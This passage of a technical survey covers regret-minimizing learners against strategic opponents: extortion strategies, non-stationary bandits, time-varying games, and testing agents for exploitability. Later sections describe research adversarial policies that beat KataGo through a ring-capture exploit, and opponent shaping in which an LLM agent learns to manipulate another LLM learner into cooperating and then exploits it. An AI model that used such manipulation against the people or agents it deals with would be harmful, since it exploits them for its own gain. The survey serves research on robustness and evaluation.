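An opponent can use its reactions to take a larger share of the gains from cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found zero-determinant strategies, which need to remember only the previous round and enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Some of them can fix the other player's average payoff.

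In Liu and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner could use the following probabilities.

| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only one cooperated | 0.35 |
| Both defected | 0 |

In the long run, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 0.2 is then three times the other player's. If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates about 64% of the time and averages a payoff of 0.745, while the other player averages 0.382. If the other player always defects, both end up with 0.2.

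Press and Dyson conclude that a player that evolves to raise its own payoff does best to accept the extortion. Here, the other player's best response is to always cooperate, and whenever its payoff rises, the extortioner's rises three times as much.

The extortion fails against a no-regret learner such as Hedge. Defecting pays more in every round, so Hedge learns to defect and the extortioner gets only 0.2. A learner that played in long blocks would see that cooperation averages nearly 0.38 and defection about 0.2, and would learn to cooperate. It would have low policy regret, because it would earn almost as much as it could by always playing one action. It would be better off than Hedge, but the extortion would work, earning the extortioner more than the 0.6 it could get from mutual cooperation.

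The learner could do better if refusing changed the extortioner's strategy. Refusing lowers the learner's payoff by about 0.18 per round and the extortioner's by about 0.55, so an extortioner that also adapts has reason to offer better terms. Policy regret leaves out this possibility because it holds the opponent's rule for reacting fixed.

Extortioners also do badly against each other. If both players use the strategy above, the two linear relations can hold only if each player averages 0.2. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) considers strategies that can avoid this outcome by recognizing their own kind. It argues that their advantage would be short-lived, because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

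The extortioner needs to know the payoffs, since the strategy depends on an exact relation between its probabilities of cooperating, as *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes. It can enforce this relation without knowing the learner's update rule, but that rule determines whether the extortioner earns 0.2 or 0.745. An optimizer that can't derive a suitable strategy by hand could train an agent to influence how the learner adapts.

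## Environments that change over time

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) describes a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, and a win pays 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best fixed action is paper, which wins 5,000 rounds and ties the rest. Hedge soon settles on paper and earns nearly 5,000, so its external regret is low. A player who switched from paper to scissors at the halfway point would have earned 10,000.

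Hedge doesn't switch from paper to scissors because scissors is 10,000 points behind at halfway and gains only one point per round after that. The learner misses half of the available points, but the opponent hasn't exploited it, since the opponent lost nearly 5,000 points and could have broken even by choosing at random. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) gives a general-sum example with the same pattern. The optimizer switches halfway and the learner misses a gain proportional to T, but the optimizer earns no more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run.

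### Measuring regret and change

Dynamic regret compares the learner's actions a_t with a sequence of actions b_t that may change over time:

Σ_t u_t(b_t) − Σ_t u_t(a_t).

In the strictest form, b_t is the best action in round t. If b_t is the same in every round, the formula gives the regret relative to that fixed action. Hedge's dynamic regret in the example is a little over 5,000.

No learner can keep dynamic regret low in every environment. If a coin toss decides in each of T rounds which of two actions gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0, every learner's total reward is T/2 on average, while the best sequence of actions gets T. A useful guarantee must therefore restrict either the comparison sequence or the environment.

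One measure, called tracking regret, compares the learner only with sequences that change action at most m times. In the rock-paper-scissors example, m = 1 is enough to include the best sequence.

Another way is to limit how much the payoffs change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, use a variation budget V. If μ_t(a) is the average payoff of action a in round t, on a scale from 0 to 1, they require

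Σ_t max_a |μ_{t+1}(a) − μ_t(a)| ≤ V.

The switch from rock to paper uses a budget of 1, because the scaled payoff of scissors rises from 0 to 1. A steady climb from 0 to 1 over the whole game would use the same amount, as would 100 jumps of 0.01. The order of the opponent's moves also matters, because alternating rock and paper would leave each fixed action's total payoff unchanged but raise the variation to nearly 10,000.

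V and m can differ greatly. If all payoffs rise and fall together, V may be large even though the best action never changes.

### Three ways to forget

A learner that discards old payoffs can respond to a change sooner. With restarts, it does this all at once:

1. Choose a block length.
2. Give every action the same weight at the start of a block.
3. Run Hedge, or EXP3 for bandit feedback, until the block ends.
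4. Discard the weights and begin the next block.

A sliding window removes old payoffs gradually. In each round, the learner adds the newest payoffs to its totals, subtracts those that are now more than τ rounds old, and uses the updated totals to choose an action. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) describes a version of UCB that calculates average payoffs and exploration bonuses from the window alone, so the learner eventually tries a neglected action again.

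Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share rule of 1998 uses the whole history but stops any action's weight from becoming negligible. After each Hedge update, the learner takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among all the actions. An action that has done badly for a long time can then recover quickly once it starts doing well.

The table compares the methods in the rock-paper-scissors example. The learning rate is 0.033 throughout, the value Hartline's formula gives for three actions and 1,000 rounds, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. For fixed share, α is 0.0001.

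| Learner | Earnings if the opponent switches halfway | Earnings if the opponent always plays rock |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge with its full history | 4,930 | 9,930 |
| Hedge restarted every 1,000 rounds | 9,320 | 9,320 |
| Hedge with a window of 1,000 rounds | 9,260 | 9,930 |
| Hedge with fixed share | 9,540 | 9,890 |

The restarting learner loses about 68 per block because it has to find the best action again. It does well here partly because a restart coincides with the switch. If the switch came in the middle of a block, the learner would earn about 500 less. The window learner needs 667 rounds, two thirds of the window's length, to move to scissors, while the fixed-share learner needs about 355.

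Fixed share has tracking regret of order sqrt(Tm(log T + log N)) for N actions, T rounds and m switches (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015, *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*). With two actions and a million rounds, this is about 3,800 for one switch and 38,000 for 100, ignoring constants. The learner must know m or have a good estimate of it to choose α well.

### The best possible rate for bandits

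A bandit learner has more difficulty with change because it sees an action's new payoff only if it tries that action. Besbes and colleagues prove that the lowest dynamic regret it can guarantee is of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions. They assume random payoffs and measure regret against the action with the highest expected payoff in each round.

Restarting EXP3 achieves this rate. With blocks of length Δ, the learner loses on the order of √Δ per block relative to the best fixed action in that block, or T/√Δ in total. As payoffs change, that fixed action may fall behind the best action in a given round, but by at most about twice the variation within the block, which adds at most 2ΔV over all rounds. Shorter blocks raise the first loss and lower the second. The two are of the same order when Δ is about (T/V)^(2/3), and substituting this value gives the rate.

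The table evaluates the rate for a million rounds, ignoring constants. The block lengths come from Besbes and colleagues' formula for two actions.

| Variation budget V | Block length | V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 11,150 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 112 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

When V = T, the rate is of order T, which guarantees nothing because no learner can lose more than 1 per round. The theorem covers budgets only up to T/K for K actions. The full rate includes a factor of K^(1/3), so it already reaches order T when V = T/K.

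An example with V = 1 shows why no algorithm can improve on the rate. Suppose the million rounds are divided into 100 blocks of 10,000. In each block, one action chosen at random pays 1 with probability 0.51, and the others pay 1 with probability 0.5. The changes between blocks add up to a variation of about 1. With a difference of only 0.01, 10,000 rounds aren't enough to identify the better action reliably. The learner therefore misses a substantial part of the 100 extra points that always choosing the better action would earn on average in each block, for a total loss on the order of 10,000 points.

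This example spreads the budget over many small changes. If the number of changes is known and doesn't grow with T, bandit algorithms can achieve dynamic regret of order √T, or about 1,000 instead of 10,000 for a million rounds.

Besbes and colleagues also simulated restarted EXP3 with two actions whose average payoffs followed sine waves. They used between 3,000 and 40,000 rounds and repeated each simulation 20,000 times. With V fixed at 3, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When V grew in proportion to √T, the measured exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83. The simulations support the general pattern, but regret grew faster over these horizons than the predicted long-run rate.

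A designer using restarts has to choose the block length from an estimate of V. The theorem also assumes that the average payoffs don't react to the learner's choices.

### Guarantees for every interval

Adaptive regret is the largest external regret over any interval of consecutive rounds. An ordinary bound on adaptive regret over T rounds is of order √T. For a million rounds, that is about 1,000, so the bound is uninformative for intervals of 1,000 rounds or fewer. Daniely and colleagues define a stronger standard, which requires the regret on every interval of length τ to be close to the best achievable in a game of that length. For a finite set of actions, this means order √τ, up to logarithmic factors.

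With full information, a learner can meet this standard by combining copies of an ordinary no-regret algorithm:

1. Divide time into intervals of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and assign a copy of the algorithm to each interval.
2. When an interval begins, start its copy with an initial weight of 1/2 or 1 divided by the square root of the interval's length, whichever is smaller.
3. In each round, choose one of the active copies with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its recommendation.
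4. Raise the weights of copies that would have done better than the learner, and lower the weights of those that would have done worse.
5. Discard each copy when its interval ends.

A long-running copy works well while payoffs are stable, and a newer one can do better after a change. At round 1,000,000, only 20 copies are active. The guarantee also covers intervals that don't match the division, because they can be split into intervals that do. For example, rounds 1 to 30 split into pieces of length 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The pieces shrink so quickly towards both ends that their combined regret is still of order √τ, where τ is the length of the whole interval.

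Low regret on every interval also implies low tracking regret. If the comparison sequence consists of m stretches with one action in each, the learner's regret against it is at most the sum of its regrets on the stretches, which is of order √(mT) even if the learner doesn't know m.

The guarantee is mainly about how fast regret grows. With the constants that Daniely and colleagues prove for two actions, an interval ending at round 1,000,000 must contain more than about 660,000 rounds for the bound to be smaller than the interval's length, and so informative. The constants are much smaller for intervals that match the division, where the bound becomes informative at roughly 10,000 rounds.

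With bandit feedback, no algorithm can meet the stronger standard. Suppose action A always pays 0.5 and B always pays 0, and a learner guarantees external regret of at most 1,000 over a million rounds. It can try B at most 2,000 times on average. If we divide the game into 4,000 intervals of 250 rounds, then in at least one interval the learner tries B at most 0.5 times on average, so with probability at least one half it doesn't try B there at all.

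Now suppose B's payoff is 1 throughout that interval and 0 everywhere else. A learner that doesn't try B during the interval can't detect the change and misses 125 points. Its expected regret on the interval is therefore at least 62.5, a quarter of the interval's length. Trying B more often could prevent this, but would increase the learner's regret over the whole game when B stayed bad. With full information, the learner would see B's payoff without playing B.

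Weaker guarantees are still possible with bandit feedback. Daniely and colleagues note that a bandit version of fixed share has tracking regret of order sqrt(TmN(log T + log N)). This bounds the total loss over the game but allows the learner to do badly on some short intervals.

### Games whose payoffs drift

Payoffs can also change because the game itself changes, as when traffic alters the delays on a network. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies two players whose payoff table can change every round. It shows that an earlier performance measure, which compares the players' total payoff with the value of the summed payoff tables, can be misleading.

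In their example, the players play matching pennies for the first half of the game. In the second half, one player can secure 1 per round by always choosing the same column. The value is 0 per round in the first half and 1 in the second, so perfect play gives that player T/2. But the single game formed by adding up all the tables has a value of 0. By the earlier measure, two players who made no mistakes would have a regret of T/2. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the total payoff with the sum of the individual rounds' values.

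Change in a repeated game can be measured in three ways: how far the equilibrium strategies move, how much the payoff table changes between rounds, and how far each table is from the average table. A game can change a lot by one measure and little by another. If the stakes in matching pennies alternated between 1 and 0.5, the table would change every round, but the equilibrium would still be an even mix. A tiny change in payoffs can also reverse which of two nearly equal actions is better, so the equilibrium can move far when the table barely changes.

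Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that runs several base learners with different step sizes and shifts weight towards those that do well, with a correction that favours stable ones. If both players use it, their total payoff stays close to the sum of the round values as long as the equilibria move little or the payoff tables stay close to their average. If only one player uses it, that player's external regret is at most of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever the opponent does. A learner facing an optimizer can rely only on this second guarantee. Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether their bounds for changing games are the best possible.

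In *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) ask whether learners can track the equilibrium itself as the game changes. They study optimistic gradient descent, which moves a strategy in the direction that would have raised its past payoff, then takes a provisional extra step on the assumption that the next payoffs will resemble the last.

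The gap in each round is the most that either player could gain by switching to a best response. If both players use the algorithm in a changing zero-sum game, the sum of the squared gaps is at most of order 1 + D. Here D combines the movement of approximate equilibria, a penalty for how approximate they are, and the squared changes in the payoff table. If 1 + D is 100 over a million rounds, the gap can exceed 0.1 in at most about 1% of rounds, ignoring constants. D uses approximate equilibria because exact ones can jump back and forth when payoffs barely change. In one sequence of games, the exact equilibria move by at least T/2 in total over T rounds, while the measure based on approximate equilibria is as close to zero as desired.

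In a fixed zero-sum game, the same family of algorithms gives both players regret of order √T, even under the strictest form of dynamic regret. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a rate of log T is possible if each player can also test a second strategy every round. They conjecture that no algorithm can improve on this.

General-sum games are harder, even when the game stays the same. If both players had low dynamic regret, each would be close to a best response in most rounds, so together they would be close to a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues use this to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee both players sublinear dynamic regret in every game, assuming that finding approximate Nash equilibria takes more than polynomial time. They also prove a tracking result for correlated equilibria, but it requires an additional learning agent to act as a mediator. They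 suspect, but do not prove, that such bounds require the mediator.

Better results are possible when the game has more structure. *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (2018) proves that in strongly monotone games, which each have a single, stable equilibrium, players' average distance from equilibrium shrinks to zero if the games change slowly enough. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) gives a tracking guarantee for players with a common cost when both their actions and outside disturbances affect the state of the system. These results assume that all players learn by suitable rules, so they don't protect a learner from an opponent that departs from those rules to exploit it.

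### Changing opponents in Markov games

In a Markov game, even competing with the best fixed policy can be infeasible if the opponent changes its behaviour between episodes. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for learners that see the state and their own payoffs but not the opponent's actions. Over K episodes of H steps, such a learner's regret can be at least of order min(√(2^H·K), K).

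The proof uses a game that works like a combination lock. The learner receives a high payoff at the end only if it makes the correct choice at each of H steps. The correct choices depend on a secret string of H bits, which stays the same across episodes. The opponent randomizes the moves between states so that they look like coin tosses whether or not the learner has chosen correctly. Only the final payoff is informative, so the learner has to search through 2^H combinations. With 20 steps, there are about a million combinations, so the learner can expect regret proportional to K until it has played on the order of a million episodes.

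This difficulty remains even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin prove similar exponential lower bounds for an opponent that picks its policy for each episode at random from a set of only H, and for one that always uses the same policy but bases its actions on the episode's history. In both cases, the opponent can make the game behave as if it had a state hidden from the learner.

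If the opponent reveals its full policy after each episode, the learner can estimate how each of its own policies would have performed. Liu, Wang and Jin give an algorithm that treats each policy as an action and has regret of order √(H⁴S²AK), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of action pairs and K the number of episodes. With five steps, ten states and four action pairs, average regret after a million episodes is about 0.5 per episode, out of a possible payoff of 5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

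Another version of the algorithm competes with policies that use the history within an episode. It restarts whenever the opponent reveals a policy it hasn't used before. Its regret stays sublinear if the number of different policies the opponent uses grows more slowly than √K. Both versions may still need too much computation. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret with polynomial dependence on the game's size, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized solution. This holds even when the game is known and the opponent reveals its policies.

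A learner can settle for the game value, which it can secure against any opponent. Tian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for this goal, with regret of order K^(2/3) even when the learner can't see the opponent's actions. The learner is then safe in a zero-sum game, but it may not profit from an opponent that plays badly.

### When the opponent causes the change

A variation budget is a reasonable assumption about consumer tastes or network traffic, but an optimizer can choose how much of the budget to use. In matching pennies, it can alternate heads and tails, which makes the variation nearly T, so the bandit bound guarantees nothing. Hedge's strict dynamic regret is then about 1 per round, but the optimizer gains only about 50 in total over 10,000 rounds at a step size of 0.01. Dynamic regret therefore greatly overstates the optimizer's gain from the learner.

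Forgetting past losses can protect a learner from some manipulation. In the earlier three-action game, the optimizer plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, relying on Mid's losses in the first half. A follow-the-leader learner that restarts after round 500 discards those losses and soon chooses Mid, so the optimizer loses about 1,000 instead of gaining 900. Hartline notes that a swap-regret learner also defeats this plan.

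An optimizer that knows the restart times can adapt. If the learner restarts every 100 rounds, the optimizer can play Up for the first 50 rounds of each block and Down for the last 50, and again gain about 0.9 per round. Shorter blocks reduce the gain against Hedge, because Hedge has less time to settle on an action. With restarts every 1,000 rounds, the optimizer gains about 0.26 per round against Hedge, compared with 0.80 in a single game of 100,000 rounds. Random restart times would make the plan harder to schedule, although an optimizer that watches the learner's choices might detect a restart. Low swap regret protects the learner even if the optimizer knows the restart times.

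In zero-sum games, each restart lets the optimizer again collect the early surplus that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe. In matching pennies with the option to pass, restarting Hedge every 1,000 rounds raises its loss against a fair coin over 10,000 rounds from about 41 to about 400. A designer should therefore base the memory length on how fast conditions outside the opponent's control change, and check how much an opponent could gain from the restarts.

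Dynamic regret is still calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves had the learner acted differently. Policy regret accounts for the opponent's reactions. Arora and colleagues extend it to comparisons that switch between actions, but their guarantee requires an opponent with limited memory.

*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) points out that no learner with a budget can guarantee low regret on every sequence. Suppose a bidder can afford only half the items in an auction. If it buys early, the seller may offer better items later, and if it waits, the later items may be worthless. The paper therefore considers optimizers that keep the same mixed strategy for a while before switching, and asks for low regret within each interval. Low swap regret provides both good performance and protection from manipulation when there are no budgets, but the paper finds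 that with budgets, the method that prevents manipulation no longer ensures low regret, so the learner needs a separate method for each.

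## Testing trained agents for exploitability

A neural network trained by trial and error, or a language model that reads the record of play and picks a move, follows some rule for turning history into choices, but usually nobody has proved a bound on that rule's regret. A tester therefore has to play against such an agent to find out whether an opponent could exploit it.

### A testing procedure

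1. Record the agent's play against a range of opponents. Each entry should contain both players' moves, the agent's probabilities if it reports them, and what each of its actions would have paid.
2. Compute external and swap regret from the record.
3. Train an opponent to maximize its own payoff against the agent.
4. Compare that opponent's average payoff with the most it could earn by playing a fixed strategy.

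Counting how often each pair of moves occurred is enough for the second step. In the earlier three-action game, for example, the learner's swap regret of 450 follows from the counts for Up with Left, Down with Left and Down with Right.

The agent's probabilities are worth recording because chance inflates swap regret computed from choices alone. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin in each of 1,000 rounds of matching pennies while its opponent alternates heads and tails. The agent's swap regret is 0 when computed from its probabilities but averages about 25 when computed from its choices, because the calculation picks the best replacement for each action after seeing the tosses. A tester who lacks the probabilities can choose the replacements using a random half of the rounds and measure their gain on the other half.

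Low regret in the record shows only how the agent did against the opponents it met. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which profit from those opponents' particular flaws but are open to exploitation themselves. The paper instead measures exploitability, the average amount that a player could gain by switching to a best response:

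e(π) = (1/N) Σ_i [max u_i(π′_i, π_−i) − u_i(π)].

Here π lists the strategies of the N players, π_−i lists everyone's except player i's, and the maximum is over player i's possible strategies π′_i. If an agent plays both sides of a two-player zero-sum game, e(π) is the average amount by which a perfect opponent would beat the game value. In small games, a linear program finds the best responses exactly.

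In larger games, the tester has to train an opponent and accept an approximate answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, an agent that plays the bidding game Liar's Poker, by training a separate opponent for each position at the table. In a small three-player version, the opponent's average reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against the later versions of Solly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two other tools. ISMCTS-BR learns a best response using tree search, while MADRID searches for situations that an agent handles badly and doesn't need to train an opponent.

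A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If it earns 0.3 per round more than the best fixed strategy, the agent is exploitable by at least that much. If it earns nothing extra, the agent may still be exploitable, because the training may have been too short or got stuck on a poor strategy. An opponent that loses 300 games in a row probably wins less than 1% of the time, but its losses are no evidence of how a different opponent would do.

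The fixed-strategy baseline is the game value in a zero-sum game and the Stackelberg value in a general-sum game. If the tester doesn't know the payoffs well enough to compute it, they can estimate it by playing each of a range of mixed strategies until the agent's behavior stabilizes. The tester should also compare the agent's payoff against the trained opponent with its payoff against the best fixed strategy, because an opponent can gain without the agent losing, as in the modified auction example.

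### Frozen agents and agents that keep learning

An agent is frozen if its rule for responding to the history of a game stays the same from one game to the next. Its opponent then faces a stable environment and can use ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error. *Beyond Reasoning* notes that a small network is enough for this.

An agent with frozen weights can still adapt within a game. A language model, for example, may respond to the record of play in its prompt, so the tester should treat the whole interaction as one game and clear the prompt before the next one.

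If the agent will keep updating its weights after deployment, testing a frozen copy can underestimate or overestimate how exploitable it is. Suppose the agent in the three-action game uses follow-the-leader, and the optimizer starts with 500 rounds of Up. A copy frozen at that point always plays Left, so no opponent can earn more than 0 against it. If the optimizer then plays Down for 100 rounds, a copy frozen after those rounds always plays Right, and an opponent can earn 2 per round against it by playing Down forever. Against the agent that keeps learning, an optimizer can earn at most about 0.9 per round.

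A learning agent needs a test that covers its whole course of learning. The tester restores the agent to its initial state, lets the opponent play a full run while the agent updates, and scores the opponent on its total payoff. The opponent then revises its plan and the tester starts another run. This takes far more play than testing a fixed agent. For example, 10,000 runs of 1,000 rounds come to ten million rounds. Varying the length of the runs also helps, because many profitable plans depend on knowing when play will end.

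### When the agent's payoffs are unknown

A tester may see an agent's moves without knowing its goal. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) give a method for this case in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, and they used it in the study of Bing advertisers described earlier.

Let v be the value of a click and ε the advertiser's regret per auction. For each alternative bid, let ΔP be the change in clicks per auction if the advertiser had always made that bid, and ΔC the change in its average payment. Regret of at most ε requires

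v·ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

for every alternative bid. The pairs of v and ε that satisfy all these inequalities form what Nekipelov and colleagues call the rationalizable set.

Suppose the log supports the following averages, and the advertiser had only two alternatives.

| | Clicks per auction | Payment per auction |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Always bidding low | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Always bidding high | 0.40 | 0.16 |

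The low bid gives v ≥ 0.60 − 10ε, and the high bid gives v ≤ 0.40 + 10ε. Both can hold only if ε is at least 0.01, and at exactly 0.01, v must be 0.50. If the tester allows a regret of 0.02, v can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60.

Bidding low half the time and high half the time would have brought the same 0.30 clicks for 0.11 instead of 0.12. So whatever a click was worth, at least one of the two fixed bids would have left the advertiser at least 0.01 better off per auction, which is the minimum regret.

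*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) reduces the method to a search that computes the regret for every candidate value from 1 to 60 and picks the value with the lowest regret. The agent's actual regret is therefore at least as high as the estimate. If a click in the example was really worth 0.70, the advertiser's regret was 0.03, three times the estimate. So a low estimate doesn't prove that the agent had no regret.

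The same inequalities work for other agents whose payoff is a weighted sum of quantities the tester can measure, such as speed and cost. The tester has to fix one weight at a nonzero value, as the auction does for price, because an agent whose weights were all zero would have no regret whatever it did. To test for swap regret, the tester groups the rounds by the action the agent took and applies the inequalities to each group separately.

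The tester also needs to know what the agent's alternative actions would have produced. Hartline notes that the tester can estimate this even from a log that contains only the results of the bids the agent made, if the agent explored enough and the tester knows its exploration probabilities.

In data from Microsoft's search advertising, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers often bid as much as 40% less than their estimated value. Some listings in each advertiser's account had almost no regret, but a large share had regret well above zero, which the researchers interpret as a sign that advertisers were still learning. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) applied the method to bidders who often changed their bids in six markets. It suggests that the shape of the rationalizable set could also help identify a bidder's learning algorithm, which an optimizer would want to know.

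### Adversarial policies against Go programs

The best-known searches for opponents of this kind have been in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Each opponent played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the opponents searched ahead, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies, but they had no access to the network's weights.

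Training the opponents took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won more than 99% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead, and more than 97% when it searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Amateurs could beat these opponents easily. The main attack gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it, which works because KataGo misjudges how safe such groups are. The attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out.

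*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first, already adopted by KataGo's developer, was to start some training games from positions that arise in the attack. The second was to train KataGo and its attacker alternately for nine rounds. The third was to train a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the vulnerability.

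Each defence did well against the attacks it had trained on. For example, KataGo's updated networks never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program. In the table, visits measure how much the defender searched before each move. KataGo needs about 64 visits to be superhuman, while the transformer program needs 32,768 to match top human players.

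| Defended program | Defender's visits | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of alternating training | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% attacker used a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then prevent it from recapturing. The others used variations of the ring attack. These look similar to people, but a program that had learned to defend against one variation often failed against another.

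If each side plays Black equally often, perfect play secures an even score, so the attacker that scored 42% didn't beat the game value, although it exposed mistakes that a human wouldn't make. The attackers in the other rows did beat the game value.

The experiments also show that failing to find an exploit can be misleading. Three of the attackers trained during the nine rounds did poorly against their targets, which might have suggested that those versions were secure, but the ninth attacker beat all of those versions, even when they searched a great deal. Likewise, the 81% attacker won only 4% of games when the same defender used 4,096 visits, while the ninth attacker won 42% against 65,536 visits.

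During the alternating training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computing power. They also suggest training methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium, and defenders that keep updating while an attacker is trying to learn their weaknesses. Their results cover KataGo networks up to May 2024.

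### Opponent shaping

The Go attackers exploited a frozen program. In opponent shaping, researchers train an agent to influence how another agent learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes the main methods, starting with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018.

An ordinary learner changes its strategy x to raise its payoff V(x, y), treating the other player's strategy y as fixed. LOLA instead raises V(x, y + Δy(x)), where Δy(x) is the other player's next learning step, which depends on x.

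Conitzer's game shows the difference. If the optimizer plays Up with probability p and the learner plays Left with probability q, the optimizer's average payoff is 2 + p − 2q. An ordinary learner in the optimizer's place would raise p, which leads to Up, Left and a payoff of 1. If the other player follows its own gradient with step size η, its next step changes q by η(2p − 1). After this step, the optimizer's payoff changes by 1 − 4η for each unit of p. LOLA therefore lowers p if η is above 1/4, because playing Down more often moves the other player towards Right.

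If η is below 1/4, LOLA raises p just as an ordinary learner would, although a patient optimizer could get a payoff of nearly 2.5 per round by committing to a mixed strategy. LOLA fails to find this strategy because it accounts for only the other player's next step. It also requires that player's learning rule, and its estimates can be very noisy.

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS, 2022) avoids these limits by treating the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game. An inner agent plays a series of episodes, and the opponent updates between them. An outer agent sets the inner agent's strategy and learns which strategies earn a high total reward across the episodes. SHAPER (2024) replaces the inner and outer agents with a single network whose memory carries over between episodes. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trains agents on long histories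 that contain traces of how the others learn, and reports cooperation in standard social dilemmas.

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every episode. The shaper updated only after the whole trial, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. The table gives average payoffs per round in games played after training.

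| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, which kept its opponent cooperating, and then gradually defected more. Its final payoff was higher than any extortion strategy could achieve. An ordinary learner with the same kind of running summary didn't exploit its opponent in this way, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the result.

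The learners in these games lacked the protection that low external regret provides. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's opponent would have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting against the shaper's same moves, so its regret was at least 0.90 per round. In matching pennies, the opponent's regret was at least 0.99 per round. Hedge would have learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and kept its losses close to zero in matching pennies, as long as the shaper couldn't predict its random draws.

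Shaping can also help both players. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on Hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, every run reached mutual Stag, and both players earned about 3.96. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) continues the work on cooperation.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model in two-action games, where each player chose an action by producing a single word or letter. They leave open whether larger models are easier or harder to shape, and whether the results would change if the players could talk.

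### Regret in language models

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured external regret in GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7b-instruct and Llama-3-70B-instruct. In each round, a model saw the payoffs or losses of every action in earlier rounds and stated the probability with which it would choose each action next. The researchers didn't tell it to minimize regret.

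No finite experiment can show that regret per round tends to zero, so Park and colleagues devised two statistical tests. One counts how often regret per round falls from one round to the next. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 18 falls in 24 comparisons would happen only about 1% of the time. The other test fits a curve proportional to t^β to the total regret after t rounds and checks whether β is below 1.

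A learner can pass both tests without being no-regret. If its regret after t rounds is 0.1t + 1, its regret per round falls every round and the fitted β is below 1, but its regret per round never drops below 0.1. Passing is therefore encouraging evidence only about the rounds tested, and Park and colleagues don't claim that any of the models is a no-regret learner.

Most models passed in most settings, including repeated games against other models. In some cases GPT-4 had less regret than standard no-regret algorithms. Over 500 rounds with randomly generated losses, GPT-4o had a β of about 0.85, compared with 0.52 to 0.68 for two standard no-regret algorithms. In those longer runs, the model saw only each action's total loss instead of the full history.

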